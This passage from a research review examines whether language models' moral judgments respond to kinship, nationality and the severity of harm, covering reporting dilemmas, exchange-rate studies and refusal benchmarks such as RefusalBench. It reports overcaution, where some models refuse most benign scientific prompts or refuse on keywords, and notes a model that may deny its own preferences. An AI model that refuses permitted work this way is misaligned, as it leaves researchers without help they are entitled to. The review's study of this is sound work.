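The negative shifts cast doubt on whether steering controls sensitivity to kinship itself. A model that ignored kinship would treat relatives and strangers alike, giving a shift of zero. A negative shift means the model broke the rule less often for relatives than it originally did for strangers, so the pattern may partly encode a general willingness to break rules. The weights make this more likely, because they favor the dilemmas in which that willingness rose. Steering the model on the version of the dilemma in which the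 gang leader is a brother would help to separate the two explanations. Adding the pattern should make the model more protective of the brother if the pattern encodes kinship, but more willing to kill him if it encodes rule-breaking.

### Reporting a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* studied closeness to the wrongdoer. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime and knows the offender to some degree. They cross four levels of severity with four levels of closeness:

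| Level | Severity, for assault | Closeness to the offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoving someone in a hallway | Stranger |
| 2 | Striking someone once and leaving a bruise | Acquaintance |
| 3 | Punching someone repeatedly and leaving visible injuries | Friend |
| 4 | Beating someone until they have fractures and need hospital care | Family |

Fraud and burglary had similar scales. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered three questions about each situation: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it and whether "you" report it. Each combination had 27 wordings, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

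Every model's answers favored reporting more when the crime was more serious and less when the offender was closer, whether the question was what was right, what the model itself would do or what people would do. Models almost always answered that reporting was right, with a median rate above 90 percent for each model, and nearly always chose it themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and these predictions varied much more with severity and closeness. For example, when someone's best friend was breaking into a house to steal valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it.

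Believing that people should report a violent friend is consistent with expecting that many won't, although the paper calls this gap an inconsistency. The more informative result is that the models' own decisions follow their judgments of what is right. A user who asks whether to report a brother will probably get much the same answer as one who asks about a stranger, even if the model predicts that most people would protect their brothers. "Do you report it?" is also an odd question for a system with no friends or family. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no usable answer to it in 18 percent of cases, though it almost always answered the other two questions.

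Reporting rates are so high that a ceiling effect may also hide some sensitivity to closeness. A fairer test would use wrongs so minor that models report even strangers only some of the time.

In the fraud prompts, someone pads their travel expenses by $20, $200, $2,000 or $20,000. This comes close to testing whether judgments track the size of a harm, but the larger sums also come with altered invoices and fabricated vendor slips, so the dishonesty grows along with the loss. The main results also combine fraud with the other crimes, so they don't show how much judgments change with each tenfold increase in money.

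The researchers counted words in the models' explanations to identify the values behind the answers. The share of words linked to loyalty rose with closeness and fell with severity, and closeness had the larger effect. However, their dictionary counts "family" as a loyalty word, so an explanation scores higher on loyalty just for mentioning the offender's family tie. A classifier applied to whole explanations produced similar patterns, so the dictionary's word list probably doesn't account for the entire result.

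In the study's small human check, four people judged 80 of the cases, and all four agreed on 61 percent of them. The models' predictions ranked the cases in nearly the same order as these judgments, with an average correlation of 0.94, but the rates differed by an average of 23 percentage points according to the paper's text and 25 according to its table. The check asked whether each case *should* be reported, although it was meant to validate predictions of what people *do*. It therefore provides little evidence that people would turn in a friend as rarely as the models predict.

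The researchers suggest that post-training may push models toward ideal answers. They compared four versions of Ai2's OLMo models. One rated reporting as right in 58 percent of cases and predicted that people would report in 75 percent. Another rated it as right in 84 percent but predicted it in only 11 percent. Training and size evidently make a large difference, but all four versions had already been post-trained, so the comparison can't show what post-training added.

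### A sick child in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali

Raiyan's last experiment varied what the paper calls cultural distance. Each model could give up to $5 for medical treatment in the United States, Moldova or Mali. Some prompts described a seven-year-old girl (Emily, Katya or Rokia), while others gave statistics about sick children in the region. There were 5,989 usable answers:

| Place | Average gift, named child | Average gift, statistics |
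|---|---|---|
| Appalachia, United States | $4.08 | $2.88 |
| Moldova | Not reported | $2.86 |
| Mali | $3.80 | $2.80 |

Models gave Emily 28 cents more than Rokia, an effect size of 0.30. Identifying the child had a far larger effect than her country, and it raised gifts in all three places. In Kogut and Ritov's 2007 study, by contrast, identifying victims raised giving only when they belonged to the donor's own group.

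Raiyan attributes the difference between countries largely to one model, gpt-oss-20b, which gave $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the far one. If all 16 models had equal weight, that $1.77 gap would account for about 11 cents of the 28-cent average difference, so other models must have contributed too. Some models, including the post-trained Llama 3 models, gave $5 whatever the child's country and so couldn't have shown a preference.

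The three descriptions differed in the child's weight as well as the country. Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28, so the child who received less was also the lightest. If the models had responded only to how ill each child seemed, Rokia should have received more. But the prompts don't give the cost of treatment, and a model could give Emily more because treatment costs more in the United States than in Mali.

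The statistics are even harder to compare, because one is 50,000 children with treatable illnesses in Appalachia and the other is 500,000 in and around Mali. In the victim-count experiment, gifts fell by about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in victims. That effect alone would more than account for the 8-cent difference here.

The prompt also doesn't include the donor's location, so the cultural distance has no clear reference point. Emily is "near" only if the model assumes the donor is American, and the model might favor American children whoever the donor is. The experiment can't isolate physical distance either, because the child's culture, wealth and health care change with her location.

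### Exchange rates between nationalities

Mazeika and colleagues found a preference in roughly the opposite direction. Their exchange rates implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The researchers warn that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

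A ratio this large can come from a modest preference combined with a weak response to numbers. Forcing a choice may exaggerate it further, because a model that rates two options equally but always breaks ties in the same direction would look biased if it couldn't give a neutral answer. In a later test that allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

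Averaging over both orders of the options made Mazeika and colleagues' utilities better at predicting held-out choices, which supports averaging as a correction for a habit of choosing by position. But averaging wouldn't correct a habit of breaking ties by nationality, because that habit favors the same country in both orders.

A pseudonymous blogger, arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, ran the published code on newer models with 11 countries. The results varied widely:

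| Model | What the model compared | Rates between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People saved from terminal illness | Closest to GPT-4o's, with Nigerians highest |
| Kimi K2 | People saved from terminal illness | Nigerians valued less than twice as much as Americans |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | People saved from terminal illness | Highest only 33 percent above lowest |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | People saved from terminal illness | Nearly equal, with Americans highest |
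| GPT-5 | Deaths | Almost perfectly equal |
| GPT-5 Nano | Deaths | Pakistanis valued almost 50 times as much as Americans |

The post is openly political, and budget limits restricted the number of runs and ruled out written reasoning. The deaths measure also produced many unusable answers. GPT-5 Nano even preferred outcomes in which more Chinese people died, which more likely reflects incoherent answers than a stable value. Still, the GPT-5 result matters because arctotherium reports that GPT-4o's original rates also came from deaths. On that measure, a large inequality in GPT-4o was nearly absent from GPT-5. These results give little support to a general claim that language models value Americans less.

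The task a model is doing can also affect how it ranks outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes either as a standalone question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Across all 50, the rankings hardly depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Among the outcomes about human life, the average correlation fell to 0.88, and to 0.71 for the two tasks that differed most.

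Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Rates from a typical pair of tasks differed by a factor of 1.55. The 2.47 figure covers every kind of outcome, from money to nuclear war, so it is not an estimate for nationalities.

They also define an exchange rate differently, dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero. Mazeika and colleagues instead calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. The factor of 2.47 therefore isn't a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure, but it is a reason to doubt that a rate from one bare question is a fixed property of the model.

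The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses a related method on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its questions are about which country the models trust more to be a force for good, and which country's growing influence they would welcome more. A model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as highly as anyone else's, so these rankings can't be used to update the exchange rates.

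A model can value harms differently across countries without being biased. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models disagree about how much compensation people in different countries should get for a one-hour delay. It notes that local wages, living costs and the real cost of the delay could justify some variation. These are good reasons to adjust a payment, but they don't make one person's death less bad than another's.

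### Agreement with impartial principles

A more general approach is to ask whether models endorse impartiality as a principle. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton et al., 2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian views. Five of its statements cover impartial beneficence, the idea that people should do the most good for everyone, even if that requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if donating it would help others a great deal. The researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the answers.

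On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), a sample of 282 people had averaged 3.65. The models varied widely:

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| People | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, but this is mainly true of the smaller ones. GPT-4 scored almost the same as people, and two other large models scored lower than people. All 15 models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

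The scale combines impartiality with a demanding view of how much people must sacrifice, and the averages don't separate the two. A model could therefore score low without favoring people who are close. Someone could believe that a stranger's life matters as much as a sister's and still deny that people must give away all their spare money.

### Do the results conflict?

Most of these studies measure different things:

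| Study | Closeness or difference | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | Victim and decision-maker | Whether to break a rule | Models break it more often for family |
| *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* | Offender and witness | Whether to report a crime | Models report family slightly less, but still usually do |
| Raiyan | Victims' countries, with the donor's country unstated | Size of a gift | Slightly more for an American child |
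| Mazeika and colleagues | Victims' countries, with no decision-maker described | Preferred state of the world | GPT-4o valued American lives less than several others |
| Marraffini and colleagues | None | Agreement with principles | Small models above people, some large ones below |

An adviser could consistently accept that a father may break a rule to save his own child, insist that he report his brother for a serious assault, and regard all lives as equally valuable. The father's reason to save his child depends on their relationship. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they apply only to a particular person. Comparing the lives of two strangers in different countries involves no such relationship, so preferring one nationality in that comparison isn't a response to closeness.

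The preference for the American child in Raiyan's experiment and GPT-4o's preference against American lives are harder to reconcile, because neither prompt gives the decision-maker a nationality. But the questions differ, since Raiyan's is about part of a $5 gift and GPT-4o's is about which state of the world is better. GPT-4o also wasn't among Raiyan's models, so no single model has shown both preferences.

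An experiment that specifies the donor's country as well as the child's could separate closeness from a preference for one nationality. These invented averages show how:

| | American child | Malian child |
|---|---|---|
| Donor in the United States | $4.20 | $3.80 |
| Donor in Mali | $3.90 | $4.10 |

The American donor gives 40 cents more to the child from the same country, and the Malian donor gives 20 cents more. The average of the two, 30 cents, is the effect of closeness. Across both donors, the American child receives an average of $4.05 and the Malian child $3.95, so the preference for American children is worth 10 cents. An experiment with only the American donor would show a 40-cent gap but could not separate these two effects. Testing physical distance would require another comparison, in which both children come from the donor's country but one lives in the next town and the other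 lives abroad.

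## Refusals and the severity of the harm at stake

Whether a model refuses a request depends on the developer's written policy, the training that implements it, the model's interpretation of the request, and separate filters that can block a request or a reply. Any of these can depend on the severity of the harm, or instead on a cruder signal, such as the topic or one alarming word.

### From written policy to refusal

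Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and, for ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Such a document can make severity matter, for instance by allowing help with a prank but not an assault. If it only lists forbidden topics, a trivial request and a catastrophic one on the same topic get the same reply.

To train a model to follow the document, developers can use its written principles as well as human raters' preferences. In Constitutional AI, as Anthropic describes it, a model evaluates its own answers against those principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and rank responses. Anthropic warns on the constitution's web page that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

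Severity can disappear during training even if the policy mentions it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model with a reward that illustrates the problem. For harmful prompts, the reward for a final answer was

reward = 1 − (the answer's highest harm score in any category)

A plain refusal contained nothing harmful, so it earned nearly the full reward whether the user wanted help insulting a neighbor or poisoning a reservoir. For a separate set of harmless prompts, the reward measured helpfulness. A model trained this way has to learn which set a request resembles, but neither reward trains it to judge how bad a harmful request is.

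Reasoning before answering could help a model weigh severity in requests it never met in training, but Kim and Kumar argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already reached. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The models' reasoning rarely explored harmful possibilities, and when it did, the final answers tended to be more harmful. Clearly harmful prompts need little deliberation, though, so this is weak evidence about borderline requests, where severity should matter most.

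The last step can happen outside the model. Developers run classifiers, separate programs that scan text for certain kinds of content. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, mentions classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI described the model's behavior as only one component of its safety strategy. A classifier may calculate a finely graded score, but somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks a message. The user sees a refusal or an error, and often can't tell whether the model or the classifier produced it.

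### The features developers ask models to weigh

Anthropic gives Claude a list of features that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves. Most have a counterpart in Jones's concept of moral intensity:

| What Claude should consider | Closest feature of the consequences |
|---|---|
| How likely the action is to lead to any harm | Probability |
| What difference Claude's help makes, for example if the information is freely available | Probability (the amount that the reply adds) |
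| How severe the harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it | Magnitude |
| How many people it affects | Magnitude |
| How vulnerable those people are | Magnitude, since the same act may hurt them more |
| Whether Claude causes the harm directly, and how responsible it is | None |
| Whether the person at risk consented | None |

The list doesn't include delay or how close the victims are to the person asking. It does include whether Claude is the "proximate cause" of a harm, but this refers to Claude's place in the chain of causes, not social or physical closeness. Anthropic also considers widespread harms generally worse than contained ones. That is reasonable if a widespread harm is also larger in total, but it doesn't settle how Claude should compare one loss of $10,000 with 10,000 losses of $1.

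Claude should weigh these harms against the benefits of helping. Anthropic tells it never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, and warns against refusing because of "possible but highly unlikely harms" or a request's superficial features. Refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word therefore goes against Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse requests that would give real help to someone trying to cause mass casualties, even when the user is probably doing vaccine research, because it considers the risk of helping the wrong person too high. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company. Claude could therefore be more reluctant to help with a request that might embarrass Anthropic than the harm to other people would justify.

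The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a red line against using its models for "critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence. Under this rule, no benefit can outweigh harms that severe. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because this would put the company in the position of judging morality very broadly. A fixed boundary makes refusals easier to predict. For requests that fall short of it, case-by-case weighing lets severity matter by degrees.

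### One reply to a thousand senders

A model usually can't check who is asking, and it replies in much the same way to everyone who sends the same message. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending a message and look for the best reply to all of them. One of its examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic considers it fine to explain what not to mix.

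The comparison is simple if the harm and the benefit are both injuries. With S senders,

injuries caused = S × m × q × h

injuries prevented = S × (1 − m) × b

Here m is the share of senders who mean harm, and q is how much the reply raises each of those senders' chance of succeeding. h is the number of people each success injures, and b is the average number of accidental injuries the reply prevents per well-meaning sender.

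Suppose that 1 percent of 1,000 senders mean harm, the reply raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success injures one person. Suppose also that the reply prevents one accidental injury for every 500 well-meaning senders. These invented figures give the first row of the table, and each later row changes only what it describes:

| Version | Injuries caused | Injuries prevented | Better policy |
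|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 1.98 | Answer |
| 60 percent of senders mean harm | 0.60 | 0.80 | Answer |
| Each success injures 100 people | 1 | 1.98 | Answer |
| Each success injures 1,000 people | 10 | 1.98 | Refuse |
| One sender in a million means harm, the reply adds 1 percentage point, and a success injures a million people | 10 | 2.00 | Refuse |

The second row shows that answering can be right even if most senders mean harm, and the last row shows that refusing can be right even if very few do. Anthropic accepts both conclusions. Models may not follow this logic in practice, since *Expected Harm* found that they refused more strongly when the threat was less likely.

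If everything else stays as in the first row, refusing becomes the better policy when each success injures 198 people. An increase from 1 victim to 100 should therefore not change the reply, even though the expected harm grows a hundredfold. So a model that answers both versions isn't necessarily ignoring severity. To test whether a model is sensitive to severity, a researcher needs requests on both sides of the switching point, or many requests with different switching points, so that the share of refusals rises gradually with severity.

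The switching point also depends heavily on guesses about senders' intent. If only 0.1 percent of senders mean harm, it rises from 198 people to 1,998. Two models could weigh consequences the same way and still judge a request differently because they rely on different assumptions about who is sending it.

A partial answer can be better than a full answer or a refusal. Listing household products to keep apart, without instructions for mixing them, keeps most of the safety benefit and gives a malicious sender little help. Anthropic asks Claude to be more hesitant when someone requests detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home. This makes sense because a larger share of the people who phrase the question that way probably mean harm.

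The constitution also includes considerations that this calculation leaves out. Anthropic says that providing such instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere. In the formula, freely available instructions would make q almost zero and leave little reason to refuse. Anthropic also considers harm that Claude causes directly generally worse than harm that another person freely chooses to cause with its help, but the formula gives an injury the same weight in both cases.

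### Three tiers of biological risk

In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared refusals at three levels of biological risk. They wrote 47 matched triples of prompts about designing or studying proteins on a computer. The three prompts in a triple set the same kind of task but concern different proteins:

| Tier | Where the protein comes from |
|---|---|
| Benign | Humans, with no biosecurity warning in the database |
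| Borderline | An organism that requires a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen |
| Dual-use | An organism that requires the highest containment (level 4) or is on the US government's list of dangerous agents, or a protein that a database labels as a toxin |

"Dual-use" means that people could use the knowledge for good or for harm. Nineteen models answered each of the 141 prompts five times. Other language models then classified the replies, and the researchers counted both direct refusals and replies that deflected the request. The combined refusal rate rose from 20.0 percent for benign prompts to 33.6 percent for borderline and 41.8 percent for dual-use ones. (These three rates leave out one model that the researchers added later.)

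To measure how well each model distinguishes the top and bottom tiers, Weidener and colleagues used an index called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate for dual-use prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one has a J of 1. A model that refuses both equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. The results for eight of the models show how much they differ:

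| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.379 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
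| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.004 |

The four Claude models, Grok 4.20 and the two GPT models account for about nine tenths of the combined rise. Among the other 11 models in the combined figures, the refusal rate rose by an average of only about 4 percentage points between the bottom and top tiers. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, and several others refused almost nothing.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes risks well. Kimi refused most often but had a J close to zero, while Grok had the highest J and only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

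GPT-5.5 is a clear exception to the upward trend, because it refused fewer borderline prompts than benign ones. The dip came from four kinds of design task. Its refusals also varied by task in a way that danger does not easily explain. Across all three tiers, it refused 97 percent of requests to write analysis scripts but 57 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure.

A model's J can fall without any change in how it treats the top tier, as happened with Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave nearly identical results, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of these were benign. It was no more cautious on dual-use prompts, because the earlier versions had already refused all of them. In Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the benchmark's online table, the later Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57 percent of benign prompts. That suggests a partial recovery,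 but two of the three models that classified its replies were new, so the rates may not be comparable.

### Refusals that come from filters

Some of these figures describe a company's whole service rather than a model's judgment. After adjusting for task and tier, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a wide margin of error (6 to 78 times). They classified 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals under the same reason, "safety policy", and interpret this as a sign that the refusals follow a few standard templates.

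That uniformity is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a service's filter blocked a reply, the researchers' procedure automatically recorded the reason as "safety policy", whatever had set off the filter. The blocked replies themselves are better evidence. In a follow-up with 36 of the prompts, the overwhelming majority of refusals from the two Claude models were blocked content rather than text in which Claude declined.

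The follow-up also changed the models' background instructions. Some described the user as an accredited researcher, and others told the model to refuse when in doubt. Across four sets of instructions, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points. Both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four sets. A filter that reacted to the content of the prompts and took little account of who was asking would be expected to produce this pattern.

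The refusals also depended on the task, not just on the names of dangerous organisms. When the target was a harmless human protein, the Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict its structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline organisms, they refused 35 percent of requests to write analysis scripts and all requests for the other seven kinds of task. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the refusals depend on how directly someone could use the result to cause harm. That would be a reasonable stand-in for likelihood, but a filter that reacts to words such as "design" could produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

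### What the three tiers measure

The tiers follow official classifications, which don't measure how much harm a reply could do. A biosafety level, for example, describes the precautions a laboratory needs. In the sample triple that Weidener and colleagues publish, the borderline protein comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. The dual-use protein is a toxin, which can't spread from person to person. A model that judged severity by the number of people at risk might well rank these two in the opposite order.

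An even bigger problem is that the tier assignment depends on the target and not on the purpose of the work. All three sample prompts ask for a new protein that binds tightly to the target. If the target is a toxin, such a protein could be the start of an antidote. Research on a countermeasure can therefore count as high-risk, and a model scores better on J for refusing it.

Suppose 30 percent of the dual-use prompts are countermeasure research that a sensible adviser would help with, and the rest deserve a refusal. A model that made the right decision every time would refuse 70 percent of the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones, for a J of 0.70, but a model that refused everything involving a listed organism or toxin would get a J of 1. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they would need experts to judge which refusals were warranted.

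The wording of the prompts also makes it hard to tell whether refusals track severity or keywords. The researchers checked that the tiers didn't differ in prompt length or technical vocabulary, but the dual-use prompt in the sample labels its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for a listed organism or toxin. A model or filter could refuse because of that label without estimating harm. The benign and dual-use prompts in the sample also differ in more than their target, since they name different software and ask for different strengths of binding.

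A separate set of 15 prompts helps to show the role of purpose. These prompts use the same kinds of high-risk targets, but they ask for something explicitly harmful and leave out any medical or defensive aim:

| Model | Refusal rate, research request | Refusal rate, harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 96% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 7% | 89% |
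| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Gemini and Nemotron seem to respond mainly to the aim of the request, which is defensible under the expected-harm standard because a stated wish to cause harm makes harm much more likely. We can't tell from Claude's refusal rates whether it distinguishes the two aims, because they are already at the maximum for research requests. The fall in GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate is puzzling, but a program classified the replies to harmful requests by searching for typical refusal phrases, and it may have missed replies that deflected.

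A model's score depends heavily on which prompts are compared. The online table calculates J from the explicitly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones, which raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.13 to 0.92 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.38 to 0.06.

To isolate severity, a researcher would have to keep the topic, the labels and the purpose fixed. In the factory story, the manager could ask for help hiding a solvent leak from the inspector in three versions, where 1, 100 or 10,000 people drink from the stream. Every version would contain the same alarming words, so a higher refusal rate for the larger groups would be much better evidence that severity influences refusals.

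### From the severity of a prompt to the severity of a reply

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) graded prompts and replies on the same four-level scale, from safe to high severity. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the rest, with no background instructions and with content filters turned off. The results therefore come closer to testing the models themselves than the RefusalBench figures for Claude do.

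The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61 percent of cases, equally severe in 36 percent, and more severe in 3 percent. The study's totals imply that about four fifths of the equal cases were harmless prompts with harmless replies, where severity could not fall. Among harmful prompts, 89 percent of replies were less severe than the prompt.

These figures can't show that the models were more careful with graver requests. A prompt of high severity can fall by one, two or three levels, while a prompt of low severity can fall only to safe. Imagine a model whose replies to any harmful prompt are safe in 85 percent of cases, low in 8 percent, medium in 5 percent and high in 2 percent, however severe the prompt is. The share of replies that are less severe than the prompt would still rise with the prompt's severity:

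| Severity of the prompt | Replies that are less severe |
|---|---|
| Low | 85% |
| Medium | 93% |
| High | 98% |

Severity has no effect on this model's replies, yet the model seems more protective when the prompt is worse. It would be fairer to compare the share of safe replies, or of refusals, at each severity level. Those two shares differ because a model can reply safely by giving helpful advice instead of refusing.

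The study's results by topic are clearer. When prompts contained harmful sexual content, 25 percent of replies did too, compared with 11 percent for self-harm, 8 percent for violence and 7 percent for hate. Most of the harmful sexual replies were exactly as severe as their prompts. However, the severity scale grades how harmful a text is, not how many people could get hurt, so a graphic scene in a story could score higher than a dry question about poisoning a water supply.

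Of the 40 replies that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe, so a filter that checked only prompts would have missed those replies. Most of the 32 reached only the lowest harmful level, and all seven high-severity replies in the study followed harmful prompts.

Checking replies automatically is also difficult. Hu and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 and compared it with the human ratings. People agreed with 82 percent of the harmful categories it flagged in prompts, but only 23 percent of those it flagged in replies. The researchers examined 329 errors in grading replies and attributed 47 percent to educational or explanatory passages and 44 percent to an overreaction to particular words. A grader can therefore flag a warning about a harm as if it were the harm itself. If developers used such a grader to train a model or filter its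 replies, it could penalize the safety advice that the constitution encourages.

### Harm signals inside models

A model's internal activity might vary with severity even if its refusals don't. As in the steering experiment on kinship, researchers can average the difference in activity between two kinds of prompt, here harmful and harmless ones. They call the resulting pattern a direction.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained simple classifiers on a small Llama model to detect 55 kinds of harm. The resulting directions were nearly the same. In almost every layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95 percent of their variation, which suggests that the model has a general signal for harmful requests.

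That signal is hard to interpret as severity. The 55 kinds of harm include weapons and racial hatred but also tax planning, so the shared direction may represent something closer to "a topic that models shouldn't handle". The classifiers also gave high scores to harmless words such as "say", "top" and "stopped". Each classifier learned to distinguish only ten harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and shared its style, which may partly explain why the directions are similar.

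Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used closer matches, such as a request to file one's own tax refund and a request to file for someone else's with a stolen ID. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and calculated a direction v for each of 11 harm categories. Then they removed the part that the category shared with a general harm direction g, scaled to have a length of one:

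category signal = v − (v · g) g

What remains is specific to the category. The researchers added it to the models' activity while the models read harmless requests, then checked whether the models now judged that the requests could cause harm and whether they refused them.

Harm judgments and refusals usually went together. In the Qwen model, however, the signal for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0 percent of cases. The signal for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1 percent. The categories that most affected harm judgments were very similar across the three models, but their effects on refusal were less consistent.

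A model can evidently detect harm without refusing, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that refusal uses only a narrow part of a model's moral representation. So although models in the whistleblowing experiment recommended reporting more serious crimes more often, they may not refuse more often when the potential harm is more severe. Park and colleagues compared categories of harm, not degrees of harm within a category. Their method could test severity if the paired prompts differed only in the number of people at risk. If the model's internal activity moved further along the general harm direction as that number grew, the model would have an internal signal of severity, and researchers could then check whether strengthening that signal led to more refusals.

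### How models word a refusal

The wording of a refusal also depends on the kind of harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories and analyzed how the models declined. The models did not provide what the user wanted in 77 percent of cases, complied fully in 17 percent and complied partly in 4 percent. Safety filters blocked the other 2 percent before any reply appeared.

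Models declined 95 percent of requests involving violent crimes and 92 percent of those involving sex-related crimes, but only 47 percent of requests for specialized advice, such as medical or financial guidance. This order is consistent with models refusing more often when the possible harm is more severe. However, requests for medical advice are also much more likely to have an innocent purpose, and answering them does more good. Under the many-senders calculation, those differences alone would justify fewer refusals, even if the worst outcome were just as bad.

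Li and colleagues grouped the categories by style of refusal and found five clusters: sexual and violent harms, non-violent misuse, intellectual property, specialized advice, and suicide and self-harm. Refusals about sexual and violent harms were the most direct and the least likely to offer a safer alternative. Refusals about suicide and self-harm expressed the most sympathy and regret, but about 40 percent of them described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could add to the shame of someone already in distress, and cite clinical guidance that recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

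The differences in style don't track the severity of the harm. Suicide is among the gravest harms, yet it gets the gentlest refusals, presumably because the person asking is also the likely victim. Sympathy also appeared in 23 percent of refusals about sex-related crimes, compared with 8 percent for hate. Some of that sympathy was for the user's presumed struggle with an urge to hurt someone, so it could sound more like an accusation than support.

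A refusal's stated reason isn't a reliable guide to the severity of the harm. Seventy percent of the refusals appealed to ethics, for example by describing the request as harmful or illegal, and 23 percent gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. Each model could have learned a standard way to decline, so this difference doesn't show that Claude weighed the harm and GPT-4o didn't. Comparing requests that involve minor and grave harm within the same category would show whether the wording gets stronger as the harm gets worse or depends only on the topic.

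## Which sensitivities are desirable

Almost everyone would want a model to be more reluctant to help hide a solvent leak when more people drink from the stream. Moral philosophy is needed to decide how much more reluctant it should be, and whether its answer should change if the harm is fifty years away or the user's sister lives downstream.

### How many people

The simplest view is that harms add up, so a thousand illnesses are a thousand times as bad as one illness of the same severity. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, apply this to harms of every size, so they hold that enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

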